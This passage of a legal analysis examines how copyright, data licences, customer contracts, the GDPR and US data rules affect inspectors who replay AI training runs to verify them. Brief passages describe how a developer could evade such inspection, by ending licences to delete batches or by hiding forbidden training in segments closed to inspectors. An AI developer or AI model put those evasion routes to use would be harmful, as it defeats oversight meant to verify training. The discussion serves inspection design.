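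Copyright law is much more favourable to scientists who check one another's runs, as in *SciCheck*. The directive's preamble suggests that member states could appoint trusted bodies to store the copies, and German law lets research organisations show the copies to individual outsiders who are checking the quality of the research.

A handover raises two more problems under Article 4. First, the exception applies only to works that the person copying them can lawfully access. An inspector can open a free web page but has no subscription to a newspaper archive that the developer pays for. The second problem is the timing of opt-outs. Suppose a publisher allowed mining in 2023, when the developer copied its site, but opted out in 2025. An inspector who copies the same articles in 2027 is making new copies after the opt-out. The directive has no rule on whether the earlier permission covers those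 copies, or new copies that the developer makes for an in-place replay.

### Temporary copies and official proceedings

Directive 2001/29, an older EU law, may permit some copying that the mining exceptions do not. Article 5(1) exempts temporary copies that are transient or incidental, form an essential part of a technical process, serve only a lawful use (or a transmission between third parties) and have no economic significance of their own. In Infopaq (2009), a case about a company that scanned newspapers and printed eleven-word extracts, the Court of Justice held that a copy is transient only if the process deletes it automatically, without a person having to decide. Tokens that pass through a chip's memory during a replay could meet this condition, but a batch saved on the inspector's disk could not. The exemption may not cover pirated books even in memory, since the Court refused it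 in 2017 to people who streamed films from illegal sources.

Public inspectors have another option in Article 5(3)(e), which allows member states to exempt uses for public security or the proper conduct of administrative, parliamentary or judicial proceedings. An inspection under a safety law or an arms-control treaty could plausibly qualify. Private auditors could not rely on this exception without official backing, because the Court held in Painer (2011) that newspapers could not invoke public security on their own initiative when they printed a photograph of a kidnapped girl. The newspapers would have had to act together with the authorities.

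The exception is optional, and national versions differ. Germany permits "individual copies" for use in proceedings before a court or public authority. That phrase probably doesn't cover 400,000 documents, and a routine check probably doesn't count as proceedings if nobody has alleged a breach. The EU's separate software directive has no equivalent exception, so copying any computer code in the batch would need another justification. An EU law on training inspections could solve these problems by expressly permitting the copying.

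### Fair use in the United States

US developers rely mainly on fair use. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a court weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market.

A.V. v. iParadigms (2009) is the closest precedent for copying works to check something. Four high-school students sued the company behind Turnitin, a service that stores students' essays and compares later ones with them to detect plagiarism. A federal appeals court found fair use even though the company copied whole essays and made money from them. The court reasoned that the company used the essays for comparison rather than for what they expressed, and that its archive did not replace them in any market.

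A replay would do well under the same reasoning. Its purpose is to confirm a calculation, which has nothing to do with why people read novels or news. Many of the works are creative, which weighs against the developer, but courts often give that factor little weight. The replay copies works in full, but it has to. It takes no sales from the authors, because it produces only weights that the developer already has.

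A rightsholder could still cite American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994), in which an oil company's scientists photocopied journal articles for their files. The court rejected fair use partly because publishers already sold licences for such copying. Publishers now license works for AI training, and they might try to charge for verification copies too. In the 2015 Google Books ruling, the appeals court took seriously the risk that hackers could steal the scanned books, and it accepted Google's scanning partly because the company guarded them well. An inspector with its own copy would have to show similar security, while in-place replay would avoid the extra copy.

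Bartz v. Anthropic and Kadrey v. Meta, both from June 2025, were the first two US rulings on whether generative AI training is fair use. In Bartz, three authors sued Anthropic over books it had used to build its models. Anthropic had bought and scanned printed copies of some books and downloaded others from pirate websites. According to AI Law Wiki's *Bartz v Anthropic PBC*, Judge William Alsup held that training was fair use but that downloading and keeping the pirated books was infringement, which their later use did not excuse. By this logic, a court would assess keeping an archive for inspectors as a separate use. An archive of scanned purchases would probably be fair use, because Alsup also accepted the scanning, but being useful to inspectors would not make a pirated archive lawful.

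Judge Vince Chhabria took a different approach in Kadrey, in which thirteen authors sued Meta. Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, but he assessed the downloads together with the training they were for. He ruled for Meta because the authors had too little evidence of harm to the market for their books, and warned that other plaintiffs might win by showing that AI-written books were crowding out human ones. A replay does not crowd out human-written books, so it would be easier to defend than the original training. His ruling binds only the thirteen authors and left open a claim that Meta shared pieces of the books with others while downloading them.

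A federal inspector might not need to rely on fair use. Under section 1498 of title 28 of the US Code, if someone infringes a copyright for the federal government and with its authorisation or consent, the owner can only claim compensation from the government, and cannot stop the use or sue the contractor who carried it out. In IRIS v. Japan Airlines (2014), an appeals court applied the equivalent patent rule to an airline that examined passports because federal law required it to. By analogy, the copyright rule could protect a developer that replays a segment on a federal inspector's orders. It would not cover an inspection by a state agency or by a private auditor acting on its own, and it does not apply to claims that arise abroad.

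### Exceptions for public bodies in the United Kingdom

UK law gives public inspectors more freedom than EU law does. Section 46 of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 exempts anything done for the purposes of the proceedings of a statutory inquiry, which includes an investigation under a power granted by legislation. If a regulator with that power investigated a training run, the exemption could cover the copies, the transfer and the replay, and it would protect the developer as well as the regulator. The word "investigation" might not cover routine sampling of every run. Parliament could fix this by passing a statute that specifically authorises the sampling, because acts authorised in that way do not infringe copyright under section 50.

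A private auditor would find UK law harder to satisfy. Its exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, and a researcher who passes a copy made under the exception to someone else without the copyright owner's permission infringes copyright.

Importing a dataset to a neutral cluster in Britain would carry another risk. Importing an article infringes copyright if the importer knows, or has reason to believe, that it is an infringing copy. A copy made abroad can count as one if making it in Britain would have infringed, so a dataset that was lawful under US fair use could be an infringing import in Britain. A statutory inquiry could probably use section 46 as a defence, but a commercial audit could not.

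### Works memorised in a checkpoint

Checkpoints can raise copyright problems as well as privacy ones, because models sometimes memorise passages and can reproduce them on request. Two European courts disagreed in November 2025 over whether such memorisation makes the model itself a copy.

In GEMA v OpenAI, a German music rights society sued over the lyrics of nine songs. OpenAI did not deny training on them. The Munich Regional Court held that the models' weights contained the lyrics, and that this was copying not covered by the text and data mining exception. Mondaq's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* notes that the case covered only GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The ruling is first-instance and open to appeal.

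A week earlier, the High Court in London had decided Getty Images v Stability AI. Getty, a picture agency, argued that bringing the image generator Stable Diffusion into Britain was importing an infringing copy. Herzog (2025) reports that the court rejected the claim and did not treat the model's weights as infringing. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the import question. Getty had dropped its claim about training during the trial for lack of evidence that the training took place in Britain. Getty lost on importing because the model contained no copies of its pictures, but the judge accepted that an "article" could be purely electronic. This matters for a neutral cluster because a training batch does contain copies of the works in it.

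Under the Munich court's reasoning, giving an inspector a checkpoint could infringe copyright even if the developer withheld all the training data. An in-place replay could also infringe if the new weights contained the same lyrics. *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, a guest post on a copyright blog, argues against this approach. It treats building a corpus and copying it during training as text and data mining, and memorisation as an accidental by-product that a defence for incidental inclusion could cover. The Munich ruling concerned finished models that reproduced lyrics for the public, and a pass-or-fail result would not reproduce any. But the court counted the lyrics in the weights as copies in their own right, so withholding the model's answers would not fully solve the problem.

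### Files the developer has to destroy

A developer that loses or settles a copyright case may have to destroy files that an inspector needs. In the Bartz settlement, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion and to destroy the files it took from two pirate libraries, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror, along with any copies that originate from those files. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval* (2025) reports that the payments cover 482,460 books. The duty to destroy files does not cover scanned copies, according to *$1.5B Anthropic Settlement Ends Authors' Class Action Lawsuit*.

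A training batch made from a pirated book is such a copy, even if it stores the book as token numbers, so the duty would appear to cover it. Deleting even a small fraction of the documents would prevent the inspector from checking the run by replay. Suppose a court ordered the destruction of one document in 10,000, scattered at random. With the earlier example's batches of 4,000 documents and segments of 100 steps, a third of the batches would lose at least one document and an average segment would lose 40, so hardly any segment would be complete enough to replay.

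The effect in Anthropic's case is probably smaller. Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser's *Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2026), filed by the authors' lawyers, cites the company's certification that it used no copies of the pirated books in any released model. If so, the deletion leaves the batches for its released models intact, so an inspector could still use them to test the certification. An inspector could not use replay to check any experimental or unreleased model trained on those files.

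The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) lists two appeals by law firms over fees and a notice of appeal from an author who objected to the terms. Wolters Kluwer's *The Bartz v. Anthropic Settlement* puts the destruction deadline at 30 days after final judgment, which would have fallen in August.

However, the duty to destroy the files is subject to legal obligations to preserve evidence, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Writer Beware mentions new lawsuits by 100 authors and publishers who left the settlement. Anthropic may have to keep some of the files as evidence for those cases. A law requiring developers to preserve training data for inspectors might have the same effect, though rightsholders would probably object that the law let the company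 keep files it had agreed to destroy.

Courts can also choose a remedy short of destruction. US law allows a judge to order "destruction or other reasonable disposition" of infringing copies, and the EU's directive on enforcing intellectual property rights requires remedies to be proportionate and to take account of third parties' interests. A judge could order the developer to give the files to an independent custodian, who would release them only for a replay. Or the inspector could replay some segments before the deletion deadline and keep only the results. That would require copyright courts to know about the inspection scheme in time, but it would also make it harder for a developer to hide a suspicious run by offering to delete its data in a settlement.

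### Inspection records as evidence for rightsholders

Developers have a financial reason to fear inspection even if the copying is lawful. To win a case over training, rightsholders have to prove that the developer used their works. Matulionyte, in *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency*, explains that this is especially hard because most developers keep their datasets secret. Like Company has run into this problem. Szpunar found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained Gemini on Like Company's articles, which is one reason he called the training questions hypothetical.

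A replay record would provide that proof, because it could show that a particular book was in a particular batch, confirmed by hashes the developer had handed over. In the United States, statutory damages range from $750 per work for ordinary infringement to $150,000 for wilful infringement, if the owner registered the copyright in time. An inspector's sample containing 1,000 such books could therefore expose a developer to claims of between $750,000 and $150 million, unless its use of them was fair.

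Confidentiality duties can reduce this risk. A law could bar inspectors from giving records to rightsholders and limit the records' use to the purpose of the inspection. Another of Szpunar's opinions, on a Belgian law that makes online platforms give publishers the information needed to work out payments, offers some support for the idea. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026) reports his view that the platforms need disclose only what is necessary, and that the publishers must keep it confidential. The case shows that disclosure under a legal duty can come with limits on who sees the information, although it does not concern inspections.

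An inspector's promise of secrecy may not be enough if a court can order the developer to produce its own copy of the report. In St. Regis Paper v. United States (1961), the Supreme Court held that the confidentiality of US census returns did not protect copies that a company kept in its files. Congress then made those copies immune from legal process, and an inspection statute could protect replay reports in the same way. Rightsholders could fairly reply that the state would then be hiding proof of infringement from its victims. A compromise would protect what the inspection creates, such as reports and lists of matches, but not the training data. Rightsholders could still seek that data in court, as The New York Times did from OpenAI.

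Inspectors could also avoid collecting the evidence. Checking whether a run exceeded a computing limit does not require a list of the books used in it, and under the EU's AI Act, regulators are not expected to check copyright work by work. With in-place replay, an inspector who receives only a pass or fail has nothing on file that would help an author sue. The developer would still hold the batches and logs, and keeping them for an inspection would preserve evidence that it might otherwise delete. A US developer that already expects a lawsuit gains little by refusing inspection for this reason, since courts can penalise it for destroying relevant records.

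## What data licences and customer contracts permit

A developer's contract with a data seller can forbid copying that copyright law would allow. The EU's copyright directive lets contracts override the general text and data mining exception, which commercial developers rely on, but not the exception for research organisations. Developers also make promises to their customers about the files and conversations those customers give them.

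Outsiders can't read the largest data deals. eWeek's *Reddit Sues Anthropic for Scraping Forums Without Permission* reports that Google and OpenAI pay the discussion site Reddit for its users' posts, that the full contracts are confidential, and that one of them may be worth $60 million. Sellers' ordinary terms are a poor guide to such deals. For example, the standard licence of the picture agency Getty Images prohibits machine learning unless the agency explicitly authorises it, so a developer has to negotiate separate terms. The public licences are a small and unrepresentative sample, mostly from research archives and companies that sell data on a standard contract, and a negotiated contract may be stricter or looser than any of them.

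### What five published licences allow

The chipmaker NVIDIA (2025) supplies some of its datasets under an August 2025 agreement written specifically for model training. A second licence from NVIDIA (2025), dated November, covers training and developing AI models. DefinedCrowd, which sells speech, text and image data, uses its *Data License Agreement* (2022) as a standard contract. The Linguistic Data Consortium (LDC), an archive hosted by the University of Pennsylvania, distributes a large collection of newspaper articles under its *User License Agreement for The New York Times Annotated Corpus (LDC2008T19)*. US government bodies that want the archive's data can join the LDC under its *Government Entity Membership Agreement*.

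| Licence | Who may use the data | Disclosure to others | Where the data may be | When the licence ends | Disclosure required by law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA, August 2025 | The company, for internal training | Forbidden | No rule | Delete within 14 days, except archival copies that a law requires | No exception |
| NVIDIA, November 2025 | Staff and contractors of the company and its affiliates | Forbidden | The company's secure network | Destroy all copies | No exception |
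| DefinedCrowd | The company, for its internal business | Only with written authorisation | No fixed place, but export rules apply | Delete or return all copies and certify it | Exception for confidential information, none in the clause on the data |
| Linguistic Data Consortium, newspaper archive | The organisation that signs, for non-commercial work | Forbidden, apart from limited excerpts | No rule | No rule | No exception |
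| Linguistic Data Consortium, government members | Employees and consultants under the agency's control | Forbidden | Sites listed in the contract | No rule on deletion | No exception |

A developer that voluntarily gave an inspector a copy would breach all five unless the seller agreed. Other sellers have similar terms. ContentX's template contract (2026) forbids disclosure to third parties "under any circumstances". The stock-image company Shutterstock lets buyers use its datasets only to train models and requires them to have security against unauthorised distribution. For a 2016 speech-search competition, the US standards agency NIST required each research group to keep the archive's data at one site and show it to nobody outside the group. Such a rule would also prevent a developer from taking the data to a neutral cluster.

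Sellers place fewer limits on the trained weights than on the data. Under NVIDIA's August agreement, the buyer is the sole owner of any model trained on the data. ContentX's terms also make the buyer sole owner, provided that outsiders cannot readily reconstruct the data from the model. So a developer may be free to give inspectors its checkpoints but not the batches of data used to train them.

A developer might get round the ban on disclosure by hiring the inspector. NVIDIA's November licence allows contractors who work on the buyer's behalf. The Kielipankki's *CLARIN RES end-user license +ND +OTHER v2.1*, a research licence from Finland's language bank, forbids disclosure to third parties but allows subcontractors, who may use the data only for the service they were hired to perform. This arrangement could work for a private auditor paid by the developer, but it would not work for a regulator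 or a team from another state, because they act on their own behalf and decide what to check.

In-place replay avoids disclosure, but the developer still has to show that the licence permits the replay. NVIDIA's August agreement allows use "solely for the purpose of internal training". A strict seller could object that a replay, although it performs training steps, is done to satisfy an inspector. The agreement also forbids storing the data for any other purpose, which would rule out an archive kept only for inspectors. ContentX's wording is broader in that it permits testing and validating models, but it bars anyone from using the data "for or on behalf of" a person other than the buyer. A replay ordered by an inspector might fall under that ban even if the developer's own staff ran it.

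Data licences can also restrict which inspection results a developer may disclose. NVIDIA's August agreement forbids the buyer to disclose test results about the datasets without consent, but exempts results about the buyer's own models. Under that exemption, a developer could disclose whether a training segment passed or failed, since that is a result about a model, but it would need NVIDIA's permission to release a report that a scanning program found forbidden material in a particular NVIDIA dataset.

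### Legal orders and voluntary inspections

Contracts often allow disclosure that the law requires. DefinedCrowd's confidentiality clause lets a company disclose confidential information in response to a valid order or request from a court, government or regulator, after giving the other side a chance to object. The clause on the data itself has no such exception. A developer could argue that the data counts as confidential information, since the contract describes it as DefinedCrowd's trade secret. DefinedCrowd could reply that it wrote the stricter clause specifically for the data. The contract also entitles DefinedCrowd to seek an injunction without proving financial loss, so it might be able to delay an inspection while a court decides.

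If the developer's own government orders the inspection, the lack of an exception in the contract usually matters less. Courts generally do not enforce a promise to disobey a valid law, so a developer that complied would have a defence if the seller sued. A foreign order is a weaker defence. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, accepts that a foreign government's order can excuse a breach, but only if the party was not at fault. A developer that had chosen to join another state's inspection scheme would struggle to meet that condition.

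A developer cannot claim legal compulsion as a defence when an inspection is voluntary, because no law requires the disclosure. Whether a contract permits disclosure to a treaty body depends largely on how its exception is worded. DefinedCrowd's exception covers requests as well as orders and does not specify which country's authorities it means, so an international inspectorate could try to rely on it. If a clause allows only disclosure "required by law", the inspectorate would need a national statute obliging the developer to cooperate.

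Some sellers restrict access by the authorities. Bloomberg Law's *Reddit Unveils Public Content Policy as License Deals Expand* (2024) reports that Reddit's content policy stops buyers from making posts available to law enforcement agencies. ZDNET's *Why Reddit's new content policy is a big win for your privacy* describes the policy more narrowly, saying that buyers may not carry out background checks, facial recognition or government surveillance, or help the police to do so. An AI regulator checking a computing limit is doing none of those things, but if the broader description is right, a developer would have to find out whether the regulator also enforces criminal law.

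### Licences that expire before the inspection

Many data licences last for a fixed number of years. Shutterstock (2023) announced a six-year agreement to supply OpenAI with training data until 2029. The publisher HarperCollins offered authors $2,500 for a three-year AI licence. Publishers Weekly (2024) reports that the literary agent Gottlieb questioned the three-year term because nobody can untrain a model when the licence ends. A developer may therefore still be selling a model after losing the right to hold some of its training data. If the contract requires the developer to delete that data, an inspector can no longer replay the training batches that contained it.

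Other licences can end at almost any time. Either side can terminate NVIDIA's August agreement on 30 days' notice. The buyer must then delete the data within 14 days, so a batch could be gone 44 days after notice is given. A template agreement for research data from CLARIN, a European network of language archives, lets the provider terminate by email for any reason, and the user must then destroy the files immediately.

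Because the buyer can give notice too, a dishonest developer could use these clauses to get rid of evidence. It could train on NVIDIA's data, cancel the agreement, delete the batches and tell the inspector that the contract required the deletion. An inspection scheme would need to bar developers from voluntarily ending a licence while their batches are still open to challenge.

A law requiring developers to keep their batches would solve part of the problem. NVIDIA's August agreement lets the buyer keep archival copies after a termination by notice if the law requires them, and a Microsoft template for sharing AI training data has a similar exception. But NVIDIA's exception permits only storage, so a developer that bought the data might have to keep a batch it had no contractual right to show or replay. The exception also doesn't apply if the buyer breaks the agreement or joins a lawsuit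 against NVIDIA over the data. The buyer must then get rid of every copy immediately.

Not all licences require developers to delete the data when the licence ends. According to the Linguistic Data Consortium's *Licensing* page, a company that joins as a commercial member keeps its rights to that year's data after its membership lapses, unless a particular collection has its own terms. A developer that bought data on those terms could keep its batches indefinitely but could not pass them on.

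### When only identifiers or links survive

If a developer deletes the data and keeps only a list of what it used, an inspector may be unable to fetch all of it again. Twitter's rules generally let researchers who had collected large numbers of tweets share only the identification numbers, so anyone who wanted the text had to download it from Twitter again. In 2018 the computer scientist Arkaitz Zubiaga tried this with 30 datasets, up to four years old, that had originally contained more than 147 million tweets. The share still available was smaller for older datasets, because users had deleted posts or closed their accounts. The remaining text was still largely representative of the original, which is enough for many social scientists, but a replay also needs the missing tweets.

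Posts can disappear much faster than the image links that Hong and colleagues tested. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* (Reagle, 2023) found that users of three popular personal-advice forums on Reddit had deleted roughly half of their submissions, most of them within the first day or week. The share of posts in training data that users later delete would probably be lower, because people delete less from forums on less sensitive topics, and a developer that collects posts months later never sees those deleted in the first week.

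Losing a small share of the documents is enough to stop a replay, just as it is when a court orders files destroyed. If 1 per cent of a run's documents were Reddit posts and users later deleted a tenth of those posts, only about 2 per cent of 4,000-document batches would remain complete.

A licence can require a developer to stop using deleted posts even if it has its own copy. In its lawsuit against Anthropic, Reddit described a service that alerts its paying licensees when users delete posts. LexBlog reports from the complaint that the licensees' contracts then require them to stop using the deleted material. Reddit's chief lawyer told Fortune (2025) that the agreements with Google and OpenAI let Reddit enforce its users' right to delete. Replaying a training batch that contains a deleted post looks like continued use of that post. The developer could ask Reddit to exempt replays, but Reddit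 would then have to tell its users that deleted posts may remain in an archive for inspectors.

### What developers promise their customers

Customer content reaches training batches mainly through consumer accounts. Anthropic may train on consumers' conversations unless they opt out in their settings, according to the clause quoted by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms. Even after a user opts out, Anthropic can still train on conversations that the user gave feedback on or that it flagged for safety review. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says that consumers can also choose in their settings whether their chats help to improve ChatGPT.

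Business customers get stronger promises. Anthropic's commercial terms bar it from training models on customer content, and an earlier contract for customers who used its models through Google's cloud had the same clause (Anthropic, 2024). Google's cloud terms forbid training on a customer's data without that customer's permission or instruction. Under its services agreement, OpenAI does not by default use business content to improve its products. The agreement's version for US government buyers adds an explicit ban on training, except for fine-tuning done solely for the customer's benefit.

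If developers keep these promises, an inspector who samples the training data of a general model should find little business content. Fine-tuning runs will contain such content, and a single customer may have supplied every document in a run.

The same contracts limit what the developer can do with that content during an inspection. OpenAI may use business content only to provide its services, comply with applicable law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. An inspection required by statute counts as complying with the law. A voluntary inspection doesn't clearly fit any of the four purposes, so a business customer could fairly complain if OpenAI showed its files to an auditor. Google's cloud terms also depend on a legal demand. They allow Google to disclose a customer's confidential information when legal process requires it, which covers demands made under regulations as well as court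 orders, and Google must try to warn the customer first.

Deletion promises cause the same trouble as expiring licences. OpenAI promises to remove deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, unless it must keep them for legal or security reasons. Read literally, that promise covers any copy in a stored training batch. A statute requiring developers to keep their batches would trigger the exception, as a court order to keep ChatGPT logs did in 2025. Some business customers choose a "zero data retention" service, under which OpenAI never stores their prompts or the answers, so those prompts cannot end up in a batch.

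### New clauses, consent and separate runs

The simplest remedy for future purchases is an inspection clause in the licence. The clause would have to name the kinds of inspector the developer may admit, including foreign and private ones if the scheme uses them. It would also have to permit replay as a use of the data and let the developer keep the batches until the inspection period ends, even if the licence expires first.

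Sellers already accept inspection when it serves them. DefinedCrowd can audit a buyer's records on reasonable notice, and the LDC can ask to see the user agreements that government staff have signed. In *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023) propose a public trust that would go further by licensing training data to commercial developers and verifying that they trained on nothing else. An inspection clause would give private sellers a milder version of that check. They have reason to want one, because *Copyright in AI Pre-Training Data Filtering* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) notes that verifying whether developers use licensed data correctly is still an open problem. A seller might still refuse to let an inspector take a copy away, or charge extra for the risk of a leak, but it has much less to fear from in-place replay.

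The developer can ask the licensors of data it has already bought to consent to inspection. This is feasible with a handful of large sellers, but their consent might not be enough. ContentX gets some of its data from other content providers, and NVIDIA's August agreement disclaims any right to license copyrighted works inside its datasets. This approach does not work for the open web. Kyrychenko and colleagues quote the US Copyright Office's view that it is "not practically possible" to license the volume and variety of content that leading systems need, and getting consent to inspection would face the same problem of scale. A developer also cannot safely change its customer terms after collecting the data. The US Federal Trade Commission warned in 2024 that companies that quietly change their terms to use people's data in new ways may be acting unfairly or deceptively.

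A developer could also train on restricted data separately. If an archive supplies 1 per cent of the documents and the developer mixes them in at random, every batch of 4,000 documents will contain about 40 from the archive, and the licence will restrict the whole run. If the developer instead saves the archive for the last few segments, an inspector can take away any earlier segment without taking archive documents. But the order of the training data can affect a model's performance, so developers may resist. Separation also lets a developer hide forbidden training in the segments it knows are closed to inspectors, where sampling the other segments won't find it. The inspector would have to replay the restricted segments where the data is held, or insist that the developer use no data it can't show.

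None of this can be done for a training run that has finished. The restricted documents are already scattered through its batches, and an honest developer will have deleted any whose licences have expired.

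## Export controls and rules on sending data abroad

When an inspector comes from another country, the developer's own government may have to approve what the inspector sees. Suppose the United States and China agree to check each other's large training runs, and each sends a team to replay a segment of a run at a developer in the other country. Even if every data seller and customer has consented, either developer could break its own country's law by showing the visiting team a training batch on a screen.

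EU law lets personal data leave the Union only if it stays protected at the destination. US restrictions depend mainly on the type of information and the recipient's nationality, while China's depend mainly on whether the recipient is a foreign authority.

### When showing data in Europe counts as sending it abroad

Chapter V of the GDPR restricts transfers of personal data to countries outside the European Economic Area (EEA) and to international organisations. The regulation does not define a transfer, so the EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2021 on the Interplay between the application of Article 3* (2023) supply a test. A transfer takes place if a party subject to the GDPR sends personal data, or makes it available, to a separate controller or processor that is outside the EEA or is an international organisation. Giving personal data to a treaty inspectorate would therefore count as a transfer even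 if the inspectorate had its headquarters inside the EU, for example in Vienna.

The EDPB treats remote access from abroad as a transfer of personal data, even if no copy is sent and the access consists only of "displaying personal data on a screen". Ireland's data protection authority took the same view in May 2025, when it fined TikTok €530 million, mainly because staff in China could remotely open European users' data and the company had not shown that the data was protected there to EU standards. TikTok appealed. A developer in Dublin that let inspectors in Beijing view a batch of training data containing personal data would have much the same problem.

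The rules are less clear if an American inspector flies to Dublin and reads the batch at the developer's desk. A transfer requires a recipient geographically outside the EU, and the inspector is in Ireland. But the EDPB treats an employee on a business trip as part of the employer, so by the same logic a government agency in Washington receives whatever its inspector reads. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) support this reading, since they describe a disclosure made at a foreign authority's direct request as a transfer and cover "every possible way" of making the data accessible to it. A careful developer would treat the visit as a transfer. If the inspector learns only whether the segment passed, no personal data becomes available to anyone abroad, and Chapter V does not apply.

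To send personal data abroad, the developer needs a ground in Chapter V of the GDPR as well as an ordinary legal basis. The simplest ground is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission declares that a country protects personal data well enough. Britain has one, so a British regulator could receive training data from Dublin without extra safeguards. The decision for the United States covers only companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework, which a government inspectorate cannot do, and China has no decision. A private auditor could sign the Commission's standard contractual clauses, but the developer would have to check that local law allows the auditor to comply with them. A foreign government is unlikely to sign the clauses because they would expose it to claims in European courts.

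### Orders from foreign authorities

Under Article 48, an order from a foreign court or authority to hand over personal data is enforceable in the EU only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. An order from a US inspectorate would therefore not be enforceable in Ireland without such an agreement. The EDPB applies the article to any official request, whatever the authority calls it, and whether or not refusal carries a penalty.

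Article 48 does not forbid the developer to cooperate, but the EDPB says the disclosure needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a ground for transfer under Chapter V. An international agreement can supply both if it lets the foreign authority request data from companies directly. If it provides only for cooperation between governments, the developer should generally refer the inspector to its own authorities. The EDPB knows of few agreements that allow direct requests. Its one example, a protocol to the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, was not yet in force when the EDPB published its guidelines in June 2025.

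To serve as a ground for sending personal data abroad, an inspection agreement would also need clauses that arms-control negotiators rarely write. These would have to give the people in the data enforceable rights, limit what the inspectorate may pass on, add safeguards for sensitive data, and provide independent supervision and redress. For example, someone whose résumé was in a replayed batch would need a way to complain about the inspectors. The parties could put these clauses in a separate binding instrument to avoid reopening the main treaty.

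Without an agreement, the developer might rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but the EDPB accepts this only "in exceptional circumstances". In an earlier opinion on US law-enforcement requests, it concluded that people's rights outweighed a company's interest in avoiding foreign penalties. The EDPB also says that a business cannot use this basis to stockpile personal data for the police if doing so is unrelated to its own commercial activity. That passage concerns criminal investigations, but an authority could apply the same reasoning to a developer that archived its batches solely in case a foreign inspector asked for them.

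Article 49 contains exceptions for transfers that have no other legal ground, and two of them might fit an inspection. The first covers transfers for important reasons of public interest, but EU or member-state law must recognise the interest, so a purely American or Chinese interest does not qualify. The second covers non-repetitive transfers that serve a company's compelling legitimate interests and concern a limited number of people. The company must notify those people and the data protection authority, and a developer could not notify everyone named in 400,000 web documents. The EDPB reads all these exceptions narrowly and associates them mainly with occasional transfers. The public-interest exception might cover a single inspection after a suspected breach, but it would not cover routine sampling.

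Many of the largest developers are American companies with European subsidiaries, so a US authority can also seek data held in Europe through the parent company. If it orders the parent to produce a batch and the parent gets it from its Irish subsidiary, Article 48 does not apply, because the authority addressed its order to a company on its own territory. The subsidiary still makes a transfer when it sends the batch, but if the parent has joined the Data Privacy Framework, the subsidiary could have a ground for the transfer that it would lack if the authority asked it directly.

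### The US rule on bulk personal data

In November 2024, reporters for WIRED bought phone-location records from an American data broker and tracked up to 189 devices inside a German air base that reportedly stores US nuclear weapons. The Department of Justice's *Preventing Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025) cites the investigation as a reason for a new rule (28 CFR Part 202), which took effect in April 2025. The rule bans some deals that would give "countries of concern" access to Americans' data and puts security conditions on others. The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela.

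The rule usually applies only above certain volumes, counted over 12 months of dealings between the same two parties. The eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the official online text, lists thresholds of 100,000 people for linked identifiers such as a name with a passport number, 10,000 people for health or financial data, 1,000 people for biometric data, 1,000 devices for precise location, and 100 people for genomes. If a dataset mixes several types, the lowest of their thresholds applies. The rule covers data even if it is encrypted or anonymised. There is no threshold for "government-related data", which includes location data from listed sensitive sites and any sensitive data that a seller markets as being about government personnel, according to Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025).

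Most text from the open web falls outside the rule, which excludes data lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media. But the data has to be public "at the time of the transaction", and an inspector may arrive years after the developer collected it. About a fifth of the image links that Hong and colleagues tested had stopped working after two years. If a page has disappeared and no public copy remains, personal details that were public when the developer copied them may now be sensitive data under the rule. A separate exemption for books, films, photographs and other expressive works would still cover much of a batch.

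Customer content could reach a threshold quickly. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a model on 15,000 records, each about a different American patient, and training uses 32 records per step. A 100-step segment contains the records of 3,200 patients. A Chinese inspector who read three separate segments in a year would see 9,600 records, and a fourth would bring the total to 12,800, above the health threshold.

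Even then, the rule applies only to four kinds of arrangement: data brokerage, vendor agreements, employment agreements and investment agreements. Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it or a "similar commercial transaction". In one official example, an American scientist shares bulk genetic data with a colleague in a country of concern for a joint paper, and the rule does not apply because no one pays for the data. An inspector who reads a batch of training data without paying looks much more like that colleague than like a buyer.

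A financial benefit could change the answer. In another example, a university in a country of concern engages in brokerage by giving an American researcher a grant on condition that the researcher shares the underlying data. A US developer that accepted Chinese inspection in return for permission to sell its model in China would also be giving access in exchange for something valuable. If the developer paid a Chinese firm to do the inspection, the contract would be a vendor agreement, which the rule permits only with prescribed security measures. Those measures are meant to keep the vendor away from the data, so they suit an in-place replay better than an inspection that involves reading the batch.

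Bringing the inspector to California would not reliably avoid the rule. A Chinese citizen counts as a "U.S. person" while in the United States, unless the Attorney General has individually designated them. But the rule also prohibits evasion, and it gives the example of a broker who invites a buyer from China to America to make the sale there. An inspector employed by the Chinese government would also be collecting the information for that government, which is itself a country of concern.

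The checkpoint could also fall under the rule. In one example, a chatbot can reproduce the health data in its training set. Selling access to the chatbot in a country of concern counts as selling the data if the company knew or should have known that it could do this. By that reasoning, removing the batch from a commercial inspection package would not be enough if the inspector could extract the same records from the weights.

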